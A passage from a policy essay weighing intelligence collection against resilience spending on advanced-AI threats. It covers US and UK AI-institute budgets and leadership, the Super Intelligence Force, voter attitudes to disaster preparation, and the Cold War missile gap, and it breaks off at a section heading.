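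His case depends on advanced AI arriving gradually and unevenly. He argues that superintelligence will come in many small steps, that some fields are too complicated for intelligence alone to master quickly, and that new discoveries take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, no single breakthrough would disarm a country, and resilience could grow along with the threat. The cyber results of April 2026 partly fit this view, since AI improved sharply at one kind of task without a matching jump in military power. They also show that defenders in one field can fall badly behind in a few months, even if progress is gradual when averaged over several years.

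Reassurance and concealment also conflict to some extent. Dispersed and hidden American data centres would be harder to attack, but they would also be harder for Chinese analysts to watch, and those analysts might assume the worst about what was inside. If China did the same, American intelligence collection would become more expensive. Mazarr also calls for transparency about American intentions, which would help only if Beijing believed what it was told.

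### Why accidents might pay for the same defences

An AI accident could bring down a power grid, as could a foreign breakthrough. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should expect damaging AI accidents as a normal part of life. Jackson takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that already had this problem. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

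Jackson thinks resilience could help even a country that loses the race to advanced AI. He argues that long-run success depends on the benefit left after accidents, misuse and disruption, and gives a hypothetical case in which a runner-up with 5 per cent lower costs eventually overtakes the winner.

Invented figures show when this works. Suppose that AI brings the winner 100 billion dollars a year and does 95 billion of harm, leaving 5 billion. A rival starts five years later, gets the same benefit and suffers 5 per cent less harm, so it keeps 9.75 billion a year. The winner's head start is worth 25 billion, which the rival makes up in a little over five years. But if AI did only 10 billion of harm a year, the head start would be worth 450 billion and the rival would gain only half a billion a year on the winner, so catching up would take 900 years. Jackson accepts that resilience is worth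 more when the risks are more severe, and on these figures it is worth far more. His argument for national advantage is therefore strong only if AI does almost as much harm as good.

His case for protection is easier to accept, because it doesn't require anyone to win a race. The measures he recommends are also more specific than those in most AI strategies:

| Who would act | Examples |
|---|---|
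| Individuals | Check important AI advice with someone else; keep some money in an account that no AI agent can use |
| Companies | Limit what agents can do and how fast; keep a way to stop them; plan for AI failures |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep manual controls; find out quickly what caused a failure; be able to stop one program without closing a whole data centre |
| State and local governments | Prepare other means of communication; establish who may cut off a facility in an emergency |
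| National government | Coordinate the rest; arrange liability and insurance; strengthen biosecurity; help displaced workers |

Most of these measures work without accurate attribution, as Jackson points out. A water company that can return to manual control does not need to know whether a Chinese hacker, a criminal or its own software caused the fault. The information he wants is mostly domestic. Local emergency managers should know which nearby companies use AI that could cause harm beyond their premises, and the public should have somewhere to report AI that misbehaves. Both kinds of information could give earlier notice of an attack in progress, though they would reveal little about a foreign laboratory.

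The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for his general point, because spending only on watching China would not have stopped it. But we can't tell from one serious incident how often similar ones will happen, and how much a defence saves in an ordinary year depends on that frequency.

### A no-regrets list made mostly of information

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025. The federation held it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology and also paid for the work. Speakers disagreed about when AGI might arrive and whether the term was useful, but there was strong agreement on taking "no-regrets" actions, which the federation describes as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without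 relying on confident predictions about AI.

The federation then drew up six options, which it is careful not to attribute to the participants:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, with observable signs that a dangerous ability is near
- test advanced models independently and set standards for risky uses
- plan and rehearse for misuse, loss of control and escalation
- set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and concerns
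- create a coordination hub for the whole government
- work more closely with allies, especially those that supply chips and other parts of AI systems

The items on this list would mostly buy information and the ability to use it, and none would buy a backup power system or a stock of drugs. Little of that information would come from spies, but the list includes signs of approaching danger that could help intelligence collectors decide which foreign results matter. One such sign might be an AI system that carries out a large part of a laboratory's research without help. A foreign laboratory could hide this, so the sign would be more reliable for domestic laboratories.

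The hub is the federation's proposal that most directly addresses the choice between collection and defence. Its design is partly based on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after the September 2001 attacks to bring together intelligence on terrorism. Staff would combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis, help agencies run exercises, and collect reports of threats, but they would not control AI development.

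If the hub worked, it could shorten the time between a warning and a response. An analyst who saw signs of a new cyber weapon could sit beside a planner who knew which hospitals were most exposed and could say which details would change the plan. The hub might also mean that fewer good reports go unread. But it would need the same scarce technical staff as every other agency, and it would have no defences of its own to deploy.

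### Whether broad benefits make defences cheap

Jackson calls many of his measures "dual-use protections", since better biosecurity would help against natural disease even if no one ever used AI to design a virus. In most of the resilience plans, the claim that standing defences are cheap relies on such benefits and needs evidence about actual costs and savings.

Jackson, Mazarr and the federation put no price on their recommendations. Jackson acknowledges that manual fallbacks are less efficient and can be costly to maintain alongside automated systems. For example, a power company that has replaced its control-room staff with software would have to keep paying people to practise work they almost never do. One of Mazarr's aims, "a radically higher degree of cybersecurity", could cost almost any amount. Without figures, a reader can't tell how much of the cost the broad benefits would cover.

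Vaccines provide one of the few large estimates. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, sets out a plan in *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) to produce vaccines within 100 days, compared with the record of 326 days during the COVID-19 pandemic. Based on modelling it cites, meeting this target in that pandemic would have saved eight million lives and $13 trillion. If such a pandemic came once in 50 years, an assumption made only for this example, the saving would average $260 billion a year worldwide. Even if the modelling overstated the benefit tenfold, the saving would still average $26 billion a year, enough to fund a great many laboratories.

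The estimate has obvious weaknesses. CEPI is asking for money to carry out the plan, the saving assumes that the plan succeeds, and no single government would receive all of the benefit. The estimate also supports investment in surge capacity, meaning laboratories, trial sites and factories that are ready to make a new vaccine, with the outbreak itself providing the warning. Ordinary disease is a good reason to pay for these, but that reason doesn't apply to shutdown switches in robots or weapons against rogue agents, which have few uses in a normal year.

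Broad benefits also tend to shrink as spending grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first billion dollars spent on hardening networks saves $1.5 billion a year from ordinary crime, the second saves $0.6 billion and the third saves $0.2 billion. The whole programme costs $3 billion and saves $2.3 billion, so it looks nearly free. But an official could spend only the first billion and come out ahead. The programme's average benefit hides the fact that the third billion costs a net $0.8 billion, which only the extra protection against advanced AI can justify.

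A government may also build defences against the wrong threat. RAND's list of biodefence measures shows how specific defences can be. One measure would clean the air in all vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it two and a half times an hour. Another would look for new pathogens every day by sequencing wastewater at ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. RAND matches its measures to particular scenarios, which it notes do not cover every kind of catastrophic biological threat. Clean air would help against ordinary flu as well as an engineered virus, but not against contaminated food. Testing airport wastewater might miss a virus released in a small town until an infected person flew somewhere.

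The best reply is to choose measures that protect against many causes of the same harm. Backups, manual controls and spare communications deal with failed systems, and there are fewer kinds of failure than kinds of attack. But a broad measure may be weak against the worst attack. Many participants in Robot Insurgency doubted that any response could be effective once rogue agents had spread so widely. If the agents were still in a hospital's network, the hospital might lose its restored records again within hours. A backup that pays for itself by reducing losses from ordinary computer crime is well worth buying, but the saving does not show that it would work in the crisis people fear most. Someone would have to test it against an attacker as capable as the one in the scenario to find out.

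Jackson gives a reasonable explanation for why companies have not already bought defences that are supposed to pay for themselves. A company with weak security can pass an infection to its customers and suppliers, so part of the benefit of its spending goes to others. It may also hesitate to spend if its partners are likely to let the infection in anyway. The total benefit can then exceed the cost even though no single company would pay. This is a good argument for government action, but the cheapest action may be to set a safety rule or make companies liable for harm they pass on, with little public spending.

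The label "no-regret" can hide these differences. Players in Robot Insurgency used it for responses that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. That would be very expensive if no attack had happened, so it fails the stricter test of being worth its cost without the threat. The federation uses the term for steps that don't depend on confident predictions about AI, which would include a coordination hub that might not be needed for ten years. Both definitions are loose enough that an agency could apply the label to almost any project it favours.

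Defenders of the term can argue, probably rightly, that plans, exercises and better contact with companies cost so little that a mistake would hardly matter. A stricter label would also risk excluding protection that a country may sensibly buy and hope never to use. But officials should state openly what that protection costs.

One practical test of a defensive measure is which existing budget would cover it if the threat from advanced AI disappeared. A hospital would still pay for backups, and a health ministry would still want faster vaccines. If no one would fund a rogue-agent response team without the AI threat, its supporters should justify it by the likelihood and size of that threat, and compare it with the intelligence the same money could buy.

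## Paying for permanent AI institutions in Washington and London

At every budget, politicians decide whether to keep paying for the people who test AI models or help a water company after an attack. The cost model leaves this out, because it treats a standing defence as something a government buys once and keeps. Intelligence funding depends on the same budgets, so an official choosing between the two needs to know how much money each gets and how likely that funding is to be renewed.

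### What each body gets

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At 3 per cent inflation, a flat budget loses about 6 per cent of its value over two years. Assuming, for illustration, that a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

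AISI, the British counterpart, is much larger and reports funding of £66 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two articles may be counting different things, but by either ratio the United States, which has the leading AI companies, spends far less than Britain on checking their models.

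Most American spending on civilian cyber defence goes through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps federal agencies and the owners of power, water and hospital systems protect their networks. The administration asked Congress for about $2.4 billion for CISA in fiscal 2026, nearly $500 million less than the agency had the year before. Its staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later.

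The budget of the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and the national work of the other American intelligence agencies, is larger still. The administration requested $81.9 billion for it in fiscal 2026, up from a request of $73.4 billion for 2025. At that rate, the programme would spend the equivalent of the testing centre's yearly budget about every hour. Military intelligence has a separate budget.

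| Body | Money | Staff | How secure the funding is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million, fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's | Annual, with no law of its own |
| AISI (UK) | About £66 million a year | More than three times CAISI's | Multi-year budget for its parent department, with no law of its own |
| CISA (US) | About $2.4 billion requested, fiscal 2026 | About 2,400, down from 3,400 | Annual, under a 2018 law |
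| National Intelligence Program (US) | $81.9 billion requested, fiscal 2026 | Classified | Annual, for agencies that mostly have their own laws |

The $82 billion intelligence total in the table pays for everything from satellites over North Korea to agents in terrorist groups, so it can't be compared directly with the $10 million for defending against foreign AI. A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the total each year, but the director's office releases no breakdown, saying that details could harm national security.

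The share of intelligence spending that goes to foreign AI would be hard to work out even with a security clearance, because the same satellite may photograph a Chinese data centre and a missile base, and an analyst who follows chip smuggling may also follow DeepSeek. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether spying on foreign AI costs more or less than the testing centre, or whether spending on it grew when the total did.

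### New names and missing directors

The testing centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025.

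The latest American name follows a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies, although it did start work on a new legal definition that Congress could adopt.

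The centre's renaming matters less than the turnover in its leadership and the restriction on its publishing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, although its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute came out later.

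The centre kept testing frontier models through the summer, and Transformer ranks its staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. But it had little influence on the government's largest decisions about AI that year, which were the export controls on two Anthropic models and the delay of one from OpenAI. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but a group of presidential advisers and business leaders then decided the matter largely without them. In the cost model's terms, the government paid for the test and got almost none of the benefit.

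Like the American centre, AISI has no power to regulate, but it has better connections. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and an interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from the American centre. AISI's funding is also more secure for now. Britain's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028-29, so AISI's parent department can plan several years ahead, though ministers could still move the money elsewhere within the department.

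The Pentagon's AI office has changed in a similar way. It is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its website lists two leaders and no one else, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty. A company or military unit that needs help in an emergency now has a harder time finding out whom to call, although the office says its programmes continue without interruption, which may well be true.

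### Whether intelligence bodies last longer

Durability can reverse the result of the cost model. In the invented example, standing defence costs $17.5 billion a year in total and warning costs $20.9 billion. Suppose the government keeps paying for the defence, but cuts and vacancies mean it works in only seven years out of ten. The share of the loss it prevents falls from 0.5 to 0.35 on average, and the total rises to $21.3 billion. Warning is then cheaper, even though its collectors miss most threats. But if the same kind of disruption lowers warning's hit rate from 0.4 to 0.28, warning costs $22.7 billion and standing defence is cheaper again. The official therefore needs to know whether intelligence bodies actually withstand political disruption better than defensive ones.

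The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) shows that even a permanent institution with strong political backing can face staff cuts. Congress created it by statute after the attacks of September 2001 to make the intelligence agencies share what they knew, and powerful committees oversee it. In 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, nevertheless planned to reduce its staff from 2,000 to about 1,300, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*.

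In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no background in national security, removed 51 more people. Sources told CBS News that no further firings were planned for the time being, and a source quoted in *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees* (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026) expected two dozen more at most. Five weeks later, Pulte announced what he called a fifth and nearly final round, which brought the reduction to about 30 per cent in a matter of weeks. *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts* (Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy, 2026) estimated that this could mean more than 300 people. If Gabbard reached her target and Pulte's percentage applies to the staff who were left, about 900 remain, fewer than half the number at the start of 2025.

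Supporters of the cuts have a serious argument. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the office had grown far beyond its original mandate, and critics in both parties have long complained that it adds bureaucracy between the agencies. Senator Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepted there was room for some cuts but warned that large ones could endanger the office's mission.

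The cuts also removed less intelligence work than it might seem, because 45 of the 51 people who left in June were on loan from other agencies and went back to them. An analyst of Chinese technology who returns to the CIA still analyses Chinese technology. But the government loses someone whose job was to notice when the CIA and the NSA each held half of the same warning. A smaller office would also find it harder to set up the Techno-Economic Intelligence Center that The Cipher Brief proposed.

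Pulte spared the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of ODNI most closely tied to the 2001 attacks. By tying money to the last threat, the memory of an attack can apparently protect a team for 25 years. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former national security adviser H.R. McMaster told Congress in July 2026 that counterterrorism had for years drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. He and other former officials wanted more counterintelligence to protect AI laboratories.

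The intelligence budget as a whole looks durable, but the offices it funds and the subjects they study do not. CISA's losses show that a defensive agency established by statute can shrink just as fast. An official who prefers collection because its funding seems safe would need to know whether the funding for collection on foreign AI is safe, and no public document shows this.

### The Super Intelligence Force

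Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. Clayton had become director of national intelligence in August, after serving as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has never worked in the technology industry, according to a tv3.lt report citing the *WSJ*.

The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. David Sacks, the previous White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie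 Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

The White House has released few details, so most of what outsiders know about the Force's tasks comes from a charter obtained by the Wall Street Journal. The Force will study the risks of AI to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. It will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report theirs. It will draw up plans for responding to AI threats while preventing regulation that would stifle innovation.

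The Force's report is due within 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the work could continue after that or pass to a government agency. The charter calls for better responses under existing legal powers, and officials expect the industry to keep doing most of the risk management. The Force therefore seems more likely to recommend plans and reporting rules than a large new defence with its own budget.

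Little has been reported since the announcement. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found in mid-October that Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington and that the group was focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Among Democrats, however, Representative Lori Trahan said the plan had no lasting strategy backed by authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would amount to more than public relations. In November the White House said that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his science advisers for a separate report on risks.

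### An intelligence chief in charge of defence

Clayton's appointment can be read as linking warning to response. As director of national intelligence, he sees reports from every agency, and he also chairs the Force, where he sits with people who can order a defence to begin. If an analyst learned that a cyber model had been stolen, Clayton could tell Hegseth the same day and ask Ferguson what the law allows the government to demand from companies. The Federation of American Scientists wanted a coordination hub with permanent staff to do much the same thing.

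The charter's list of risks also supports this reading, because it includes farming, water and emergency services, which spy chiefs don't usually deal with. A report on these risks could lead to spending on resilience. Some people told the Associated Press that moving AI safety officials closer to the president might give them more prominence and perhaps bring more money to their centre, which has only $10 million.

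The appointment could also be read as tilting policy towards intelligence. Clayton told CNBC in September that AI was a national security issue, and he argued against a pause because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. An official who sees AI mainly as a race will want to know how quickly rivals are progressing, and intelligence collection is more useful for that than defences such as backup generators.

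Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that the agencies had already sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. They have the computers and security-cleared staff to do it well, but they would probably classify the results. A hospital could not then read them to find out whether a model can break into its records system. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would suffer.

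Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the testing centre have also begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry or the president. Nobody has identified a finding that changed for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to spot one now that publication has stopped.

So far the evidence fits both readings. The charter mostly covers domestic and defensive subjects, but the people and habits come from national security. Spending would be better evidence than the membership list. If the report leads to a request for more testers at the Commerce Department and more engineers at CISA, that would support the first reading. It could instead lead to a larger classified programme, which would support the second, though the public may never see how much was spent.

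### Why prevention wins few votes

When a hospital repairs its network and avoids an attack, its patients don't know that one might have happened, and the politician who paid for the repair can't prove that it mattered. After an attack, everyone can see the cancelled operations and the minister who arrives with emergency funds. If voters reward what they can see, politicians have a reason to wait for an attack before spending.

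In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this using American natural disasters. They combined county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending. They then compared how the president's party fared in counties that received different amounts of spending on disaster relief and on preparation. Voters rewarded the party for relief spending but gave it no measurable reward for spending on preparation.

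Healy and Malhotra also compared how much counties had spent on preparation with the damage they suffered later, and estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. On that estimate, the federal government was passing up a very good investment because preparation did not win votes.

The $15 figure is an average for floods, storms and similar disasters, which recur in the same places and engineers understand well. It can't be applied to AI, where nobody has a record of damage to compare. The result is also a correlation, however carefully the two researchers controlled for differences between counties. A county that applies for preparation money may be better run than its neighbour, and might have suffered less damage even without the grant.

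Later researchers have disputed the explanation for this pattern more than the pattern itself. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to show that sensible voters could behave this way. Voters can see that relief is needed after a flood, but beforehand they can't tell whether a new levee is necessary or a gift to the politician's friends in the construction business. Distrust alone could then explain why preparation wins no votes, and the remedy would be credible, independent evidence of need.

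Voters can also remember for longer than the word "myopic" implies. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) studied the German government's generous response to the Elbe flood of August 2002. The response raised the main governing party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas at the election a month later, and a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election in 2005. But voters were grateful for relief, which gives politicians another reason to prefer it to preparation.

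AI may differ from floods because the public is frightened before any disaster has happened. The Associated Press describes mounting anxiety about AI agents and says that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning. Those changes included a voluntary accord with companies, a new vocabulary and the Force, all of which were cheap and quick to announce. Fear can evidently get a government to act early, but governments still tend to choose actions voters can see over less visible ones, such as funding a three-year training budget for incident responders.

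Intelligence agencies also struggle to show their successes, since a warning that prevents an attack usually stays secret. But their budgets are secret too, so voters can't object to the cost. When intelligence fails, commissions ask what the agencies knew and often recommend giving them more people. Defensive agencies seldom gain from failure in this way, because the public is more likely to ask why nobody saw the attack coming than why the backups were old. This may partly explain why total intelligence spending holds up so well, although Healy and Malhotra's study did not examine it.

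### How to make a defence last

Putting the testing centre into law is the remedy with the most support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to do so. The bill would double the centre's budget to $20 million a year. Obernolte argues that each new administration should not have to start a new agency. A bipartisan Senate bill would also make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A committee passed an earlier version in 2024, but it went no further.

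A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not guarantee it staff or money, as ODNI and CISA have both found. It would do more good if it gave the centre duties that others depend on. Congress could, for instance, require the Commerce Department to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model, and to publish a version of that assessment. At present, nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has to consider the centre's findings. But a small staff could spend all its time on compulsory assessments, and companies that now share their models voluntarily might share less if they expected the faults to be published.

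Multi-year funding deals more directly with the risk of annual budgeting. A team that knows its budget for three years can offer proper contracts and train people for emergencies that may not come until the third year. Finland goes further and finances its emergency stocks from a levy outside the ordinary budget. But someone has to choose the sum in advance, and nobody knows what it should be for AI. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because the real need was impossible to know. If Congress had decided in 2024 to fix the budget at $10 million for five years, the funding would have been secure but far too small.

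Pay is a further obstacle that secure funding only partly removes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in private companies. He wants to attract them for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service. This could bring in people who know the newest models, but they would leave just as they learned how the government works. A response team that loses a third of its members each year has to keep repeating its training.

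The most promising remedy may be to give a defensive team useful work on ordinary days. Associated Press compares AI testing to the work of the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car buyers use those ratings every year, so people can see the agency's value even when no scandal is in the news. A centre that told hospitals and schools which models were safe to buy would have customers who would complain if it closed. The work would also keep its engineers' skills fresh, which slows readiness decay. The administration took away the centre's main chance of winning such support when it stopped publication.

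Everyday work can crowd out preparation for emergencies, however. Kratsios wants the centre to concentrate on technical standards, which industry likes and which would probably protect the centre's budget. But committees write standards slowly, and people who do this all year may be no better at stopping an attack in the first six hours. A team that runs security checks for hospitals is better prepared for an emergency, because it already knows the networks it would have to defend. Even so, a manager under pressure will cancel the yearly crisis rehearsal before the weekly inspections, because the hospitals would notice only the missing inspections.

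## American reconnaissance and the missile gap

Voters seldom reward preparation, but a frightened government may still consider spending enormous sums on protection. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American officials feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Four years later, satellite photographs helped to show that this supposed Soviet lead, known as the missile gap, did not exist. The episode is the strongest historical case for intelligence collection, because the US government was considering very expensive defences when it started paying for better intelligence.

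### What protection would have cost

A month after Sputnik, the Security Resources Panel, known as the Gaither panel after its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, gave President Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). The study had begun in April to examine how fallout shelters fitted in with other civil defence proposals, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and more than ninety specialists took part. The panel recommended a nationwide shelter programme and larger, better protected forces.

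The shelters alone would have cost $22.5 billion. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, Leo Hoegh, who ran federal civil defence, compared that sum with the $40 billion the country spent on military protection every year. He argued that shelters would help prevent a war, because an enemy who knew that Americans could survive an attack would expect them to retaliate.

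War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, puts the cost of the panel's defensive measures at $25 billion or more between 1958 and 1963, or about $229 billion in 2020 dollars. Eisenhower's budget officials told him they expected a deficit of $19 billion with the shelters, and that the report's other proposals would raise it to $36 billion over five years, according to a record of the discussion published by the human rights group ICAAD. On those figures, the other proposals would have cost $17 billion, so the whole package would have cost about as much as a year of military spending.

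### How the estimates fell

American analysts could count Soviet bombers fairly well because they had good information on aircraft production and on which units flew which planes. The CIA (1961) acknowledged that they relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles, including what they knew of Soviet military thinking and of how the Soviet Union usually planned its weapons. In effect, they were partly estimating how many missiles Soviet leaders would want.

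The agencies' estimates differed by a factor of four. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the 1960 estimates, which appear below with those of September 1961.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
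| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and the services that competed with it for money gave the lowest. There was so little evidence that each service could believe what suited it, so this pattern doesn't prove that anyone distorted the evidence.

By May 1961 the CIA was re-examining its estimates of Soviet missile numbers. According to Gresham, a popular military historian, the joint estimate of June 1961 was 50 to 100 missiles. In September the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a document now published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Their forecast for mid-1963 was less than a third of what the CIA had expected a year earlier.

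Analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in unsuspected places. They knew what to look for because launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at Soviet test ranges. But they claimed good coverage of only a little over half the territory where ICBMs were most likely, and the upper figure of 25 allowed for complexes they had missed. Gresham writes that, besides photographs, they had evidence from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West and was later executed.

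The new evidence also showed why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. An analyst who knew that the missile flew well and that Soviet leaders wanted a large force could easily have forecast hundreds of them.

Better collection lowered the estimate of Soviet ICBMs but not of medium-range missiles. The agencies still estimated that there were 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. This was essentially the June figure, but the agencies were now more confident in it. They had also learned that most or all of these missiles were at fixed sites rather than mobile. A European government that read the estimate would have had no reason to cut its defences. The Air Force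 rejected the new ICBM figures and said the Soviet force was already a serious threat to American nuclear bases.

### Slow to start and quick to stop

The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, since 1956. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. Richelson (2007) recounts in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* that the loss also made Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, more anxious to keep the satellites secret.

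Reconnaissance satellites took much longer to arrive than officials wanted. The Air Force issued its requirement for one in March 1955. Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, doubted that the planned system, which would scan its film in orbit and send the pictures down by radio, could work well enough with existing technology. They wanted a simpler satellite that dropped its film to earth in a capsule. Eisenhower approved this project, CORONA, in February 1958 and gave it to the CIA.

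The first CORONA vehicle flew in January 1959, at the start of what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* calls a "string of failures". According to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, twelve missions failed because of faults in the rocket, the satellite or the recovery of the capsule. The thirteenth worked but carried no film. The first full success came on 18 August 1960, when a satellite photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory and brought back more film than all the U-2 flights of the previous four years.

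The United States was without overhead photographs of the Soviet Union only from May to August 1960. The gap was short partly because of luck and partly because work on the replacement, CORONA, had begun two years before the U-2 was shot down. CORONA took 30 months from approval to its first film. If Eisenhower had approved it only after the U-2 was lost, and development had taken as long, the first pictures would have arrived in November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis.

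The first successful photographs did not change the estimates at once, because they showed nothing smaller than about 40 feet across and covered only part of the Soviet Union. The sharp revision came 13 months after the first film and more than three and a half years after Eisenhower approved the project. The Gaither panel had proposed building its defences between 1958 and 1963. If Eisenhower had accepted that plan, the government would have committed much of the money before it learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

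Soviet action could also have stopped satellite reconnaissance, as it had the U-2 flights. According to an NRO document, satellites supplied most of what the United States knew about Soviet strategic forces, but needed a "permissive environment, both political and physical". They worked because Moscow did not shoot at them or create a crisis over them. American officials feared that admitting to the flights would force the Soviet Union to react, so they guarded the secret closely.

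Secrecy made the photographs less useful. Richelson writes that in January 1962 a defence official at the centre that interpreted the images complained about restrictions on information about a new CORONA camera. The restrictions had left other organisations unable to prepare for its pictures. One of these was Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and missiles. The official thought that national security had already suffered as a result. Voters could not see the evidence either. The missile gap was a major issue in the 1960 presidential election, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need to Know*, and Kennedy's own administration later said the gap had never really existed.

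### Testing President Johnson's claim

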